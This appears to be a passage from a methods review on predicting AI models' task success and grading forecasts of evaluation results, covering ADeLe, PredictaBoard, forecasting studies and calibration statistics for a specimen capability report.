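Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so an obvious improvement is to use more information about each task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system that describes each question with 19 numbers. Eleven measure how much the question requires abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure how much knowledge it requires. The other three measure how unusual the question is, how much work it involves, and how hard it is to guess the answer.

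Most of the scales run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A puzzle about someone's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for the amount of work separates long questions from difficult ones. An exercise with ten simple additions is easier to get wrong than one with a single addition, but needs no more mathematical skill.

A language model assigned the scores for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict success from each question's 19 scores. They compared these forests with two other predictors. One used averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text.

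They tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks left out of the training:

| Average over 15 models | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe: ECE | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings: ECE | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Trained Llama: ECE | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| ADeLe: AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
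| Word embeddings: AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained Llama: AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

(More accurate models have more weight in the averages.)

ADeLe was almost perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, its ECE more than tripled but was still much lower than the other two predictors'. ADeLe ranked questions better than the trained Llama only when the questions were less familiar.

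Calibration and ranking sometimes worsened by very different amounts. For GPT-4o, ADeLe's ECE rose from 0.014 on familiar tasks to 0.058 on new benchmarks, while its AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. For o1, a reasoning model, the ECE hardly changed (0.011 to 0.015), but the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

The main results give one ECE for each AI model, not for each task or benchmark, so errors in some subjects could be larger than these figures suggest, as they were with the Zuse models' pooled figures. Anyone using ADeLe for a particular subject should first check its calibration on that subject.

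Zhou and colleagues think that performance fell on new benchmarks mainly because the training questions did not cover enough combinations of demands. They expect more varied questions to fix this, but have not tested it. Few of the questions were also hard enough for the best models of the time, which often succeeded even at the top level. This would be a bigger problem with today's much stronger models.

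For GPT-4o, the embeddings predictor had an AUROC of 0.398 on new benchmarks, worse than guessing. The test itself may be part of the reason. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% of those in another of equal size. A predictor that learns only the average success rate of the benchmark it was trained on would give 0.9 to every question in the hard benchmark and 0.1 to every question in the easy one. Pooling these predictions would give an AUROC of 0.10. Evaluators who leave out whole benchmarks should therefore also calculate AUROC within each one.

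### Prediction within a single benchmark

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) present *PredictaBoard*, a test for predictors that see only the question, not the AI model's answer. They trained predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, and tested them on the rest. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard statistical methods and applied the 12 resulting combinations to 41 language models, giving 492 predictor-model pairs.

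Most of the pairs had AUROCs close to chance, and only a few had AUROCs near 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also used Winkler's score, a version of the Brier score that is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always states the model's average accuracy. The best pairs scored about 0.15, and some scored below zero.

The embeddings predictor in the ADeLe study did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.805 on familiar tasks. The gap probably reflects the range of questions as well as the studies' different embeddings and AI models. The ADeLe questions came from 20 benchmarks, so a predictor could raise its AUROC just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. That ability helps less on MMLU-Pro, which is a single benchmark.

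PredictaBoard also measures the share of questions an AI model can answer within an error limit when it skips those with the lowest predicted success, as Imam did for the Zuse models. A more accurate model doesn't always score higher on this measure. In an invented example, one system answers 66% of questions correctly and another 50%, but the second system's failures are much easier to predict (the Brier scores of their predictors are 0.132 and 0.029), so it can answer more questions within the error limit.

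With errors limited to 20%, the best pairs could answer a good share of MMLU-Pro. That limit was not very demanding, since the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero for every predictor at limits below 5%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the predictors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning questions. Models could answer a smaller share of these questions within the error limits, and different pairs performed best. The best predictor on a familiar benchmark may therefore not be the best on a new one.

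## Forecasts of evaluation results under different conditions

People also forecast the results of whole evaluations, such as how many participants in a trial will succeed or what score next year's models will reach on a benchmark. Like success probabilities for single tasks, these forecasts need a stated capability setting. In two recent cases, forecasters gave a separate number for each setting, which makes their errors easier to locate.

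### A trial with and without language models

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks within eight weeks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were asked to predict both shares before the results were in.

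| | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points |

(The differences are between two medians, so they may not match what any one forecaster expected.)

The squared errors, with success rates written as numbers between 0 and 1, are:

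| | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0029 | 0.0475 | 0.0268 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0002 | 0.0117 | 0.0088 |
| Virologists | 0.0549 | 0.1211 | 0.0130 |

The median forecast for the group with models was 21.8 points too high. Of this, 5.4 points came from overestimating how well novices would do without models, and the other 16.4 came from expecting the models to help. Most of the superforecasters' error (9.4 of 10.8 points) also came from expecting the models to help. By contrast, two-thirds of the virologists' error came from overestimating novices in general, and their forecast of the models' benefit was more accurate than the full sample's.

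The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of the effect is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. In percentage points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to +7, which excludes the forecast of +15. The two comparisons differ because so few people succeeded without models, and doubling a rate of 3% adds only three points. The forecasters expected too many extra successes, but the trial doesn't rule out the doubling they expected.

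A forecast's accuracy also depended on which outcome it was compared with. On one of the three core tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (P = 0.059), so a forecast of +15 points would have been about right. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

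The ranking of the forecasters is uncertain too. When Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.73 for internet only and 0.24 with models). Both success rates were low, so forecasters who tended to give low numbers did well. That tendency would not always help, since experts and superforecasters in an earlier study by the same institute underestimated AI progress, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*.

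### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) gives separate forecasts of January 2026 benchmark scores for two capability settings, which it calls low and high elicitation. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety risks, published the forecasts in February 2025.

Low elicitation on coding and cybersecurity tasks meant giving every model the same simple scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent). It had a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and no extra computing power for techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts. High elicitation meant the best published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

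To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line relating the leading models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. In tests on past results from six other benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 points, but some of these tests covered only two months.

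Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025:

| | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the best published SWE-bench score, so its result tests the high forecast, which was six points too high. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* states that the model had no budget for extended thinking on this benchmark, which is not what one would expect from high elicitation. With such a budget, it scored slightly lower, at 80.6%, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

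The closest public match for the low forecast is a ranking in which SWE-bench's developers run every model in a simple loop with only a command shell. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Opus 4.5 ranked first with 76.8%, 23 points above the low forecast. However, the model ran with a high level of reasoning, which uses extra computing power that the low setting was meant to exclude, so neither score fits cleanly into one setting.

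If we accept the two scores as the best available, the settings differed by 4 points, while the forecasters had predicted a difference of 33 points. As in the laboratory trial, they greatly overestimated the difference.

Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a command-line scaffold with OpenAI's Codex. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by 4.2 points and the scores of two smaller versions by 12.4 and 14.7 points. A forecaster who raises every model's predicted score by the same amount for good elicitation will therefore be wrong about some of them.

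On Cybench, the result was above both forecasts, so both were too low whichever setting the result belongs to. RE-Bench is harder to judge. On its scale, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts, so the score is not a success rate. Pimpale and colleagues made only a low-elicitation forecast because METR, which supplied the data, had put little effort into elicitation. The score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the forecast.

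Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. They expected this around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. By September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI had recorded a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5, which used only a command shell. Agents therefore passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than the low-elicitation forecast.

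Some of that 97% may not reflect coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which made these extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. One that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the flawed ones. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes for some tasks from memory, which may help explain such scores. (Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.)

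A forecasting question should define its setting precisely enough to determine later which results count. The survey behind Epoch AI's figures accepted only single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this excluded a reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3, which was the best of five attempts. The question should also specify the scaffold version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits.

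### Many forecasters, few outcomes

These results cannot show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because there were too few outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people each give an 80% chance to the same event. They will look underconfident by 20 points if it happens and overconfident by 80 if it doesn't. Neither result shows whether 80% was a good estimate, and asking more people would not help.

More participants in the laboratory trial would make the success rates more precise but would not solve the problem either, because everyone in a group had the same tasks and the same kind of help. A forecaster who misjudged the models' usefulness was wrong about all 77 people in the group with access to them.

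Calibration varied by question in Epoch AI's survey, where participants could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the result, which suggests slight underconfidence. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did, which suggests overconfidence.

Across all seven questions with such ranges, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to 80%. If the ranges were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. Treating the seven questions as the sample gives a standard error of about 4 points. Even 4 points may be too small, since the questions all concern AI in the same year.

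An evaluator needs about 84 independent outcomes to tell whether a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time or only 60%, if the difference must equal two standard errors. Checking each task category or capability setting separately would take about 84 outcomes in each.

A single outcome can count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain of the opposite, and it can help people compare forecasts of that event. Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters on 12 questions, but all 12 concerned the same trial, so the ranking mainly shows who understood that trial best.

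Forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models, which would provide more outcomes to check forecasts against. After learning the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the group with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. The actual result could still fall outside this range, because even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would typically move the result for 77 participants by about three percentage points.

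### Prediction evaluations

One way to get more outcomes is to make prediction part of the evaluation. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations", which test how well someone can predict a model's results on new tests from its results on earlier ones. In his main example, a regulator tests a developer before approving a model:

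1. The developer submits the model and its initial evaluation results.
2. The regulator builds new tests of the same category of task, perhaps with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a detailed description of the tests under supervision, without being able to run them.
4. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each test, answering yes or no.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

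If the developer's forecasts are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how the model will behave in new situations. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Probabilities would be more informative than yes-or-no answers, and the regulator could grade them with a proper scoring rule. Chan's example treats 50% accuracy as chance level, but a developer whose model fails 90% of the tests could be right 90% of the time by always predicting failure.

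Grading forecasts by category would catch errors that cancel out in the overall average. Suppose half of the tests are ordinary programming and half are cyberattacks. The developer predicts 60% success on programming and 5% on attacks, but the model achieves 45% and 20%. The predicted and actual averages are both 32.5%, so the developer looks well calibrated overall, even though it underestimated the more dangerous ability by a factor of four.

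Chan suggests varying the tools available to the model, and asks whether developers should make separate predictions for different amounts of computing power. They probably should, since the difference between capability settings was a major source of error in both the laboratory trial and Apollo's forecasts.

Chan notes that underestimating a model's abilities may do more harm than overestimating them, but that penalizing it more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate. Suppose the regulator uses squared error but triples the penalty on tests that the model passes. A developer who believes the chance of success is 20% would then get the best expected score by stating

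(3 × 0.2)/(3 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well, or penalizing consistent overestimation. The regulator could also keep a proper scoring rule and build its caution into the decision, for example by requiring safeguards whenever the predicted chance of a dangerous success is above 10%.

The tests may be too easy to predict. If they closely resemble the initial evaluations, the developer can repeat the earlier success rates as its forecasts. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. A simple statistical predictor, such as METR's curve, could be another baseline. Tests can also be too hard to predict. If nobody can predict the results well, a poor grade is little evidence about a particular developer.

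A second problem is that a developer could secretly run the tests beforehand and predict the results perfectly without understanding the model. Chan expects this temptation to be strongest when a regulator does the grading. If the developer runs the final tests itself, it could also alter the results to match its predictions. Public benchmarks are especially unsuitable because the developer may already know its model's score. The model may also have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, in which case even an accurate prediction is weak evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar tasks.

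The third objection is that collecting predictions takes resources. Chan acknowledges that a developer could run a wider range of evaluations without predicting the results. That would show how the model behaves in more situations, but not how well the developer can predict its behavior in untested ones. When an evaluation is already planned, collecting predictions first takes few additional resources.

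Human trials are much more expensive. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though it sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. At that rate, collecting 84 outcomes would take 21 years, even if the two groups in each trial counted as independent outcomes.

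Automated tests can produce hundreds of results in a few days, but results from one model are not fully independent. A developer that misjudges its new model's general ability will be wrong about many tests at once, so a regulator would need to grade the developer's predictions for several models.

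## How to report success predictions in a capability evaluation

Developers seldom publish the figures needed to check predictions category by category. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave scores on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave any measure of calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included one, but later releases did not continue the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases.

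Most benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong, so to report success predictions, a developer only has to add a confidence for each answer. This extra work is probably not the main obstacle to reporting them.

### A specimen report

Suppose an evaluator sorts 300 tasks into three categories before running anything, then has an AI agent attempt each task once. The agent has a command shell but no internet access, and it can run at most 100 commands per attempt. Before each attempt, the evaluator gives the task to a separate copy of the agent's model, which outputs a probability that the agent's work will pass a set of automated tests.

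| | Tasks | Mean prediction | Success rate | Overconfidence gap in points (95% interval) | Brier score | Brier score from predicting each category's own rate | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 200 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −10 (−15 to −5) | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.73 (0.65–0.81) |
| Security | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +20 (+9 to +31) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.71 (0.59–0.82) |
| Research | 40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | +25 (+9 to +41) | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.50 (0.35–0.65) |
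| Every task counts equally | 300 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.7 (−4 to +5) | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.70 (0.64–0.75) |
| Every category counts equally | 300 | 0.65 | 0.53 | +12 (+5 to +18) | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) |

The pooled gap is less than one point, and its interval is the narrowest of the five. But the predictions are 10 points too low for software, 20 too high for security and 25 too high for research, and none of those three intervals includes zero.

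To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example only ever states 0.8 or 0.4:

| Stated probability | Software | Security | Research | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 135 of 150 succeed (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 163 of 205 (79.5%) |
| 0.4 | 25 of 50 succeed (50%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 37 of 95 (38.9%) |

A reliability diagram for all 300 tasks would look almost perfect, with an ECE of 0.007. Calculated within the categories, the ECE is 0.14.

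The intervals for the gaps take little work. A category's gap G is the average of p − Y over its n tasks, so if B is the category's Brier score, the standard error is

SE = √((B − G²)/n)

For research, this is √((0.34 − 0.25²)/40), or about 8.3 points, and 1.96 times that gives the 16 points on either side. For the two combined rows, the standard error is

SE = √(Σ w_g² SE_g²)

where w_g is the weight of category g. The weights are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 if every task counts equally, and a third each if every category does.

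### What the entries are for

The report should include the date on which the evaluator fixed the categories, since readers otherwise can't rule out that somebody chose them to make the predictor look better calibrated. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice, which means writing down and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the results, before testing begins. A preregistration document could easily include the categories and their weights.

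A benchmark's own labels aren't always good categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated how hard 22 language models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Chemistry questions, though, were clearly harder for the models than physics or biology questions. An evaluator who wants to group tasks by difficulty could use earlier models' results, which are available before the new model's results are.

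The report should include the exact question the predictor was asked and what information it could see, since wording alone can change a model's stated confidence. For the capability evaluation itself, the International Network recommends recording the model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the reasoning effort and whether the model's safeguards were on. The company matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies.

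Safeguards matter for predictions because a refusal normally counts as a failure. If the agent had refused 12 of the 60 security tasks, and could otherwise have completed those 12, the refusals alone would account for the 20-point gap. The predictor might have judged the agent's ability correctly but failed to account for refusals.

Comparing the mean prediction with the success rate shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average. Comparing the predictor's Brier score with the score from always predicting each category's success rate shows whether the predictions add information beyond those rates. Over all 300 tasks, the predictor's Brier score was 0.187, which is better than the 0.222 from always predicting the overall success rate but the same as the score from predicting each category's success rate.

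That baseline has a small unfair advantage because the evaluator calculates it from the same results used to score it. A fairer version predicts each task's result from the success rate of the other tasks in its category. This raises the baseline's security score from 0.240 to 0.248, so the predictor now does slightly better than the baseline instead of tying with it. For research, the baseline's score becomes 0.252, still far better than the predictor's 0.340.

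AUROC helps with choosing a remedy. In security, the predictor ranks tasks fairly well, and subtracting 0.2 from every prediction would improve the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.200. In research, tasks succeed 40% of the time whichever number the model states, so on these results a user should ignore the predictions and assume 40%. (The sample has only 16 research successes, and the true AUROC could be as high as 0.65.)

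The report should also include the grading rules and how often a person checked the grades, because errors in the answer key can make a well-calibrated predictor look overconfident.

A full report also includes the item-level data, with one row for each attempt containing the task's label, category and family, the prediction, the result and the settings. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults in benchmarks can't be diagnosed from overall scores. One warning sign they describe is a question that otherwise strong models tend to get wrong, which may mean that the answer key is wrong. Finding such questions takes item-level results from many models, and they have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect them.

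With item-level data on success predictions, a reader can also test whether the predictor fails on long tasks, or on tasks in one programming language, without repeating the evaluation. Publishing the tasks themselves would let future models train on them, and some security tasks may be too dangerous to publish. But the data is still useful if the evaluator replaces each task with an anonymous label.

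### Several attempts at each task

More attempts make the success rates more precise, but how much more depends on what the rates are supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of that kind that could have been in the test.

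Suppose the agent attempts each of the 60 security tasks five times and succeeds 40% of the time, and that half of the variance in the results comes from differences in task difficulty and half from luck on each attempt. The 95% margin of error is then about 4 points for benchmark accuracy, since five attempts average out much of the luck. For generalized accuracy it is about 10 points, because the evaluator still has only 60 tasks. Treating the 300 attempts as independent would incorrectly give 5.5 points for both.

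A prediction about these 60 tasks needs the first margin. Most users care about the security tasks they will have next month, so the intervals in the specimen report use the second margin. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and the same could happen with two predictors.

Repeated attempts also show how predictable the results are. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about tables and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions, so a predictor that recognises the hard questions could do well. On the logic task, more of the variation is luck, which a predictor can't anticipate, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute a worse Brier score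 there to the predictor.

### Small categories

The research interval runs from 9 to 41 points, so the predictor might be anywhere from slightly overconfident to nearly useless. Narrowing the margin from 16 points to 10 would take about 107 tasks instead of 40. Below about 20 tasks, the formula becomes unreliable. For example, if an agent completes all five tasks in a category, the usual standard error of its success rate is zero, but an exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%.

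Even the intervals in the specimen report are too narrow if the tasks come in families, such as five versions of the same bug. If m is the number of tasks in each family and ρ is the correlation between prediction errors in the same family, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 60 security tasks contain about as much information as 27 independent ones.

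The evaluator can calculate an interval without knowing the correlation by resampling whole families. The 60 security tasks would form 12 families, so the evaluator draws 12 families at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap for the tasks in them. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator uses the range of the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. The method works less well for research, because resampling from only eight families tends to make the interval too narrow.

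Each added category also brings another chance of a false alarm. With 20 perfectly calibrated and independent categories, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which widens every interval.

| Gap in points | Independent tasks | Families of five | Families of five, Bonferroni correction |
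|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −15.0 to −5.0 | −17.4 to −2.6 | −19.1 to −0.9 |
| Security | +8.7 to +31.3 | +3.2 to +36.8 | −0.5 to +40.5 |
| Research | +8.7 to +41.3 | +0.8 to +49.2 | −4.6 to +54.6 |

After both adjustments, only the software gap is clearly different from zero, even though it is the smallest of the three.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The p-values here are 0.008, 0.020 and 0.043, so all three gaps pass. An evaluator who chooses between the two methods after seeing the results can get either answer, so this choice is also best made in advance.

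Recalibration also uses up tasks. The International Network advises evaluators to tune their methods on one part of the data, typically 70% to 80%, and to report results only on the rest. It adds that the number of tasks usually matters more than the percentage. An evaluator who tuned a correction for the security predictions this way would have about 15 tasks left to test it on, and a margin of error of more than 20 points. Evaluators can instead divide the task families into five groups and test on each in turn, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's curve.

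### Errors that come from the bins

Sampling error makes a single gap uncertain but does not bias it. Binned measures are biased upward, because they square the gaps or take their absolute values, which keeps random errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

Suppose a perfect predictor's results fall into K cells, where a cell is one bin in one category. In a cell with n tasks and a true success rate r, the observed rate differs from r by chance, and the average squared difference is r(1 − r)/n. The cell's weight in the reliability term is n/N, where N is the total number of tasks. Multiplying the two gives r(1 − r)/N for each cell, whatever its size. If r is similar everywhere, the whole reliability term is therefore too high by about

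K · r(1 − r)/N

| 400 tasks, 50% succeed, perfect predictor | Tasks per cell | Expected reliability term | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gap for each of eight categories | 50 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Ten bins, all tasks together | 40 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Ten bins in each of eight categories | 5 | 0.050 | 0.19 |

With 80 cells, a predictor with no errors appears to be off by 19 points on average. Its false reliability term of 0.05 is larger than the real one of 0.04 in the earlier software and security example. An evaluator who moved from the second row to the third might conclude that pooling had hidden a lot of miscalibration, when there was none.

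The specimen report has only six cells, and chance would add about 0.004 to its reliability term. The measured value is 0.028, so most of it reflects miscalibration rather than chance.

The easiest remedy is to use fewer bins, or to use none and report a single gap for each category, but errors can then cancel within a category. The research gap of 25 points is an average of 40 points for predictions of 0.8 and zero for predictions of 0.4, so it is worth using two bins per category where there are enough tasks.

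An evaluator who needs more bins can simulate a perfectly calibrated predictor by drawing random outcomes from the stated probabilities. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what ECE to expect from chance alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that ECE is statistically biased and depends on bins that researchers rarely justify. The Brier score needs no bins, though its reliability and resolution terms do.

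### Borrowing information from other categories

A hierarchical model treats the categories as related, so that the large ones help to estimate the small ones. Suppose the average gap across many categories is A, the true gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of τ, and one category has a measured gap G with standard error s. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the best estimate of that category's true gap is

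A + τ²/(τ² + s²) · (G − A)

Suppose the average gap across categories, A, is 5 points, and the standard deviation of the true gaps, τ, is 10 points. A category with ten tasks has a measured gap of 35 points, with a standard error of 15. The adjusted estimate keeps 10²/(10² + 15²) = 100/325, or 0.31, of the measured gap's distance from A. This lowers the estimate from 35 points to 14 and its uncertainty from 15 points to about 8. A category with 200 tasks and the same measured gap has a standard error of about 3.5, so its estimate only drops to 32.

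*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to evaluation results. In the simplest of these models, the number of correct answers in each domain depends on that domain's success rate, and the log-odds of the success rates come from a shared normal distribution. The software estimates the success rates and the distribution's average and spread together, starting from priors (assumptions about which values are plausible).

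HiBayES models success rates, but an evaluator could adapt it to predictions by writing

log-odds of success = log-odds of the prediction + b_g

and letting the corrections b_g come from the shared distribution. The security predictions in the specimen fit this formula exactly. A stated 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should be 0.6 (1.5 to 1), and a stated 0.4 (2 to 3) should be 0.2 (1 to 4). Both need their odds multiplied by 0.375, which makes b_g −0.98.

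Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimate success rates of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The method's overall estimate is halfway between these two rates, whereas an ordinary average of all the answers would be about 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning.

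Luettgau and colleagues describe the ordinary standard errors as misleadingly narrow, but they are comparing a single standard error with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, practically the same as theirs. With thousands of answers, there is little need to borrow information from other results. The method is useful mainly for small samples, and they recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results.

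Their rule that two results are equivalent if one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other is risky with samples of that size. In the specimen report, the success rate for security has an interval of about 29% to 53%, and the one for research about 26% to 55%. The rule treats them as equivalent, although the true rates could differ by almost 20 points in either direction. A category with fewer tasks has a wider interval, which is more likely to contain another category's interval.

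NIST AI 800-3 uses a related technique, the generalized linear mixed model, which gives each question its own difficulty, drawn from a shared distribution. Keller and colleagues tested it with the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. When its assumptions fitted the data, the technique gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

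The extra precision depends on these assumptions. The most important is that nothing known in advance sets one category apart from the others. Suppose the ten-task category consists of cyberattacks, and the agent's true chance of success on them is 35 points higher than predicted, while predictions across categories are still 5 points too high on average. The hierarchical estimate would, on average, show the cyberattack predictions as only about 7 points too low. For a category like this, the evaluator should report the raw gap beside the adjusted one, or leave the category out of the shared distribution.

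Priors also matter more when there is less data. The prior in the Claude example implies that domains differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. The two domains actually differ by about 1.8, and 8,025 answers were enough to outweigh the prior. A handful of small categories might not provide enough data to do that. If the spread stayed at 0.1, the estimate for a category with 40 tasks and a 40% success rate would be pulled about 91% of the way to the average.

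Luettgau and colleagues answer that a prior is at least a stated assumption that others can criticise, and they recommend checking beforehand that it implies sensible results. They also list ways to check that the fitting worked, such as running it four times from different starting points and confirming that the runs agree. An evaluation team without a statistician may do better with simple gaps and intervals that don't understate the uncertainty.

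### What the official guidance covers

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. In July, the International Network was still citing the initial draft. AI 800-3, by contrast, is a finished report.

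In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, Smith (2026) reports that NIST's AI 800-2 draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator who followed all this would produce much of the specimen report, including the success rates, their intervals and the capability settings.

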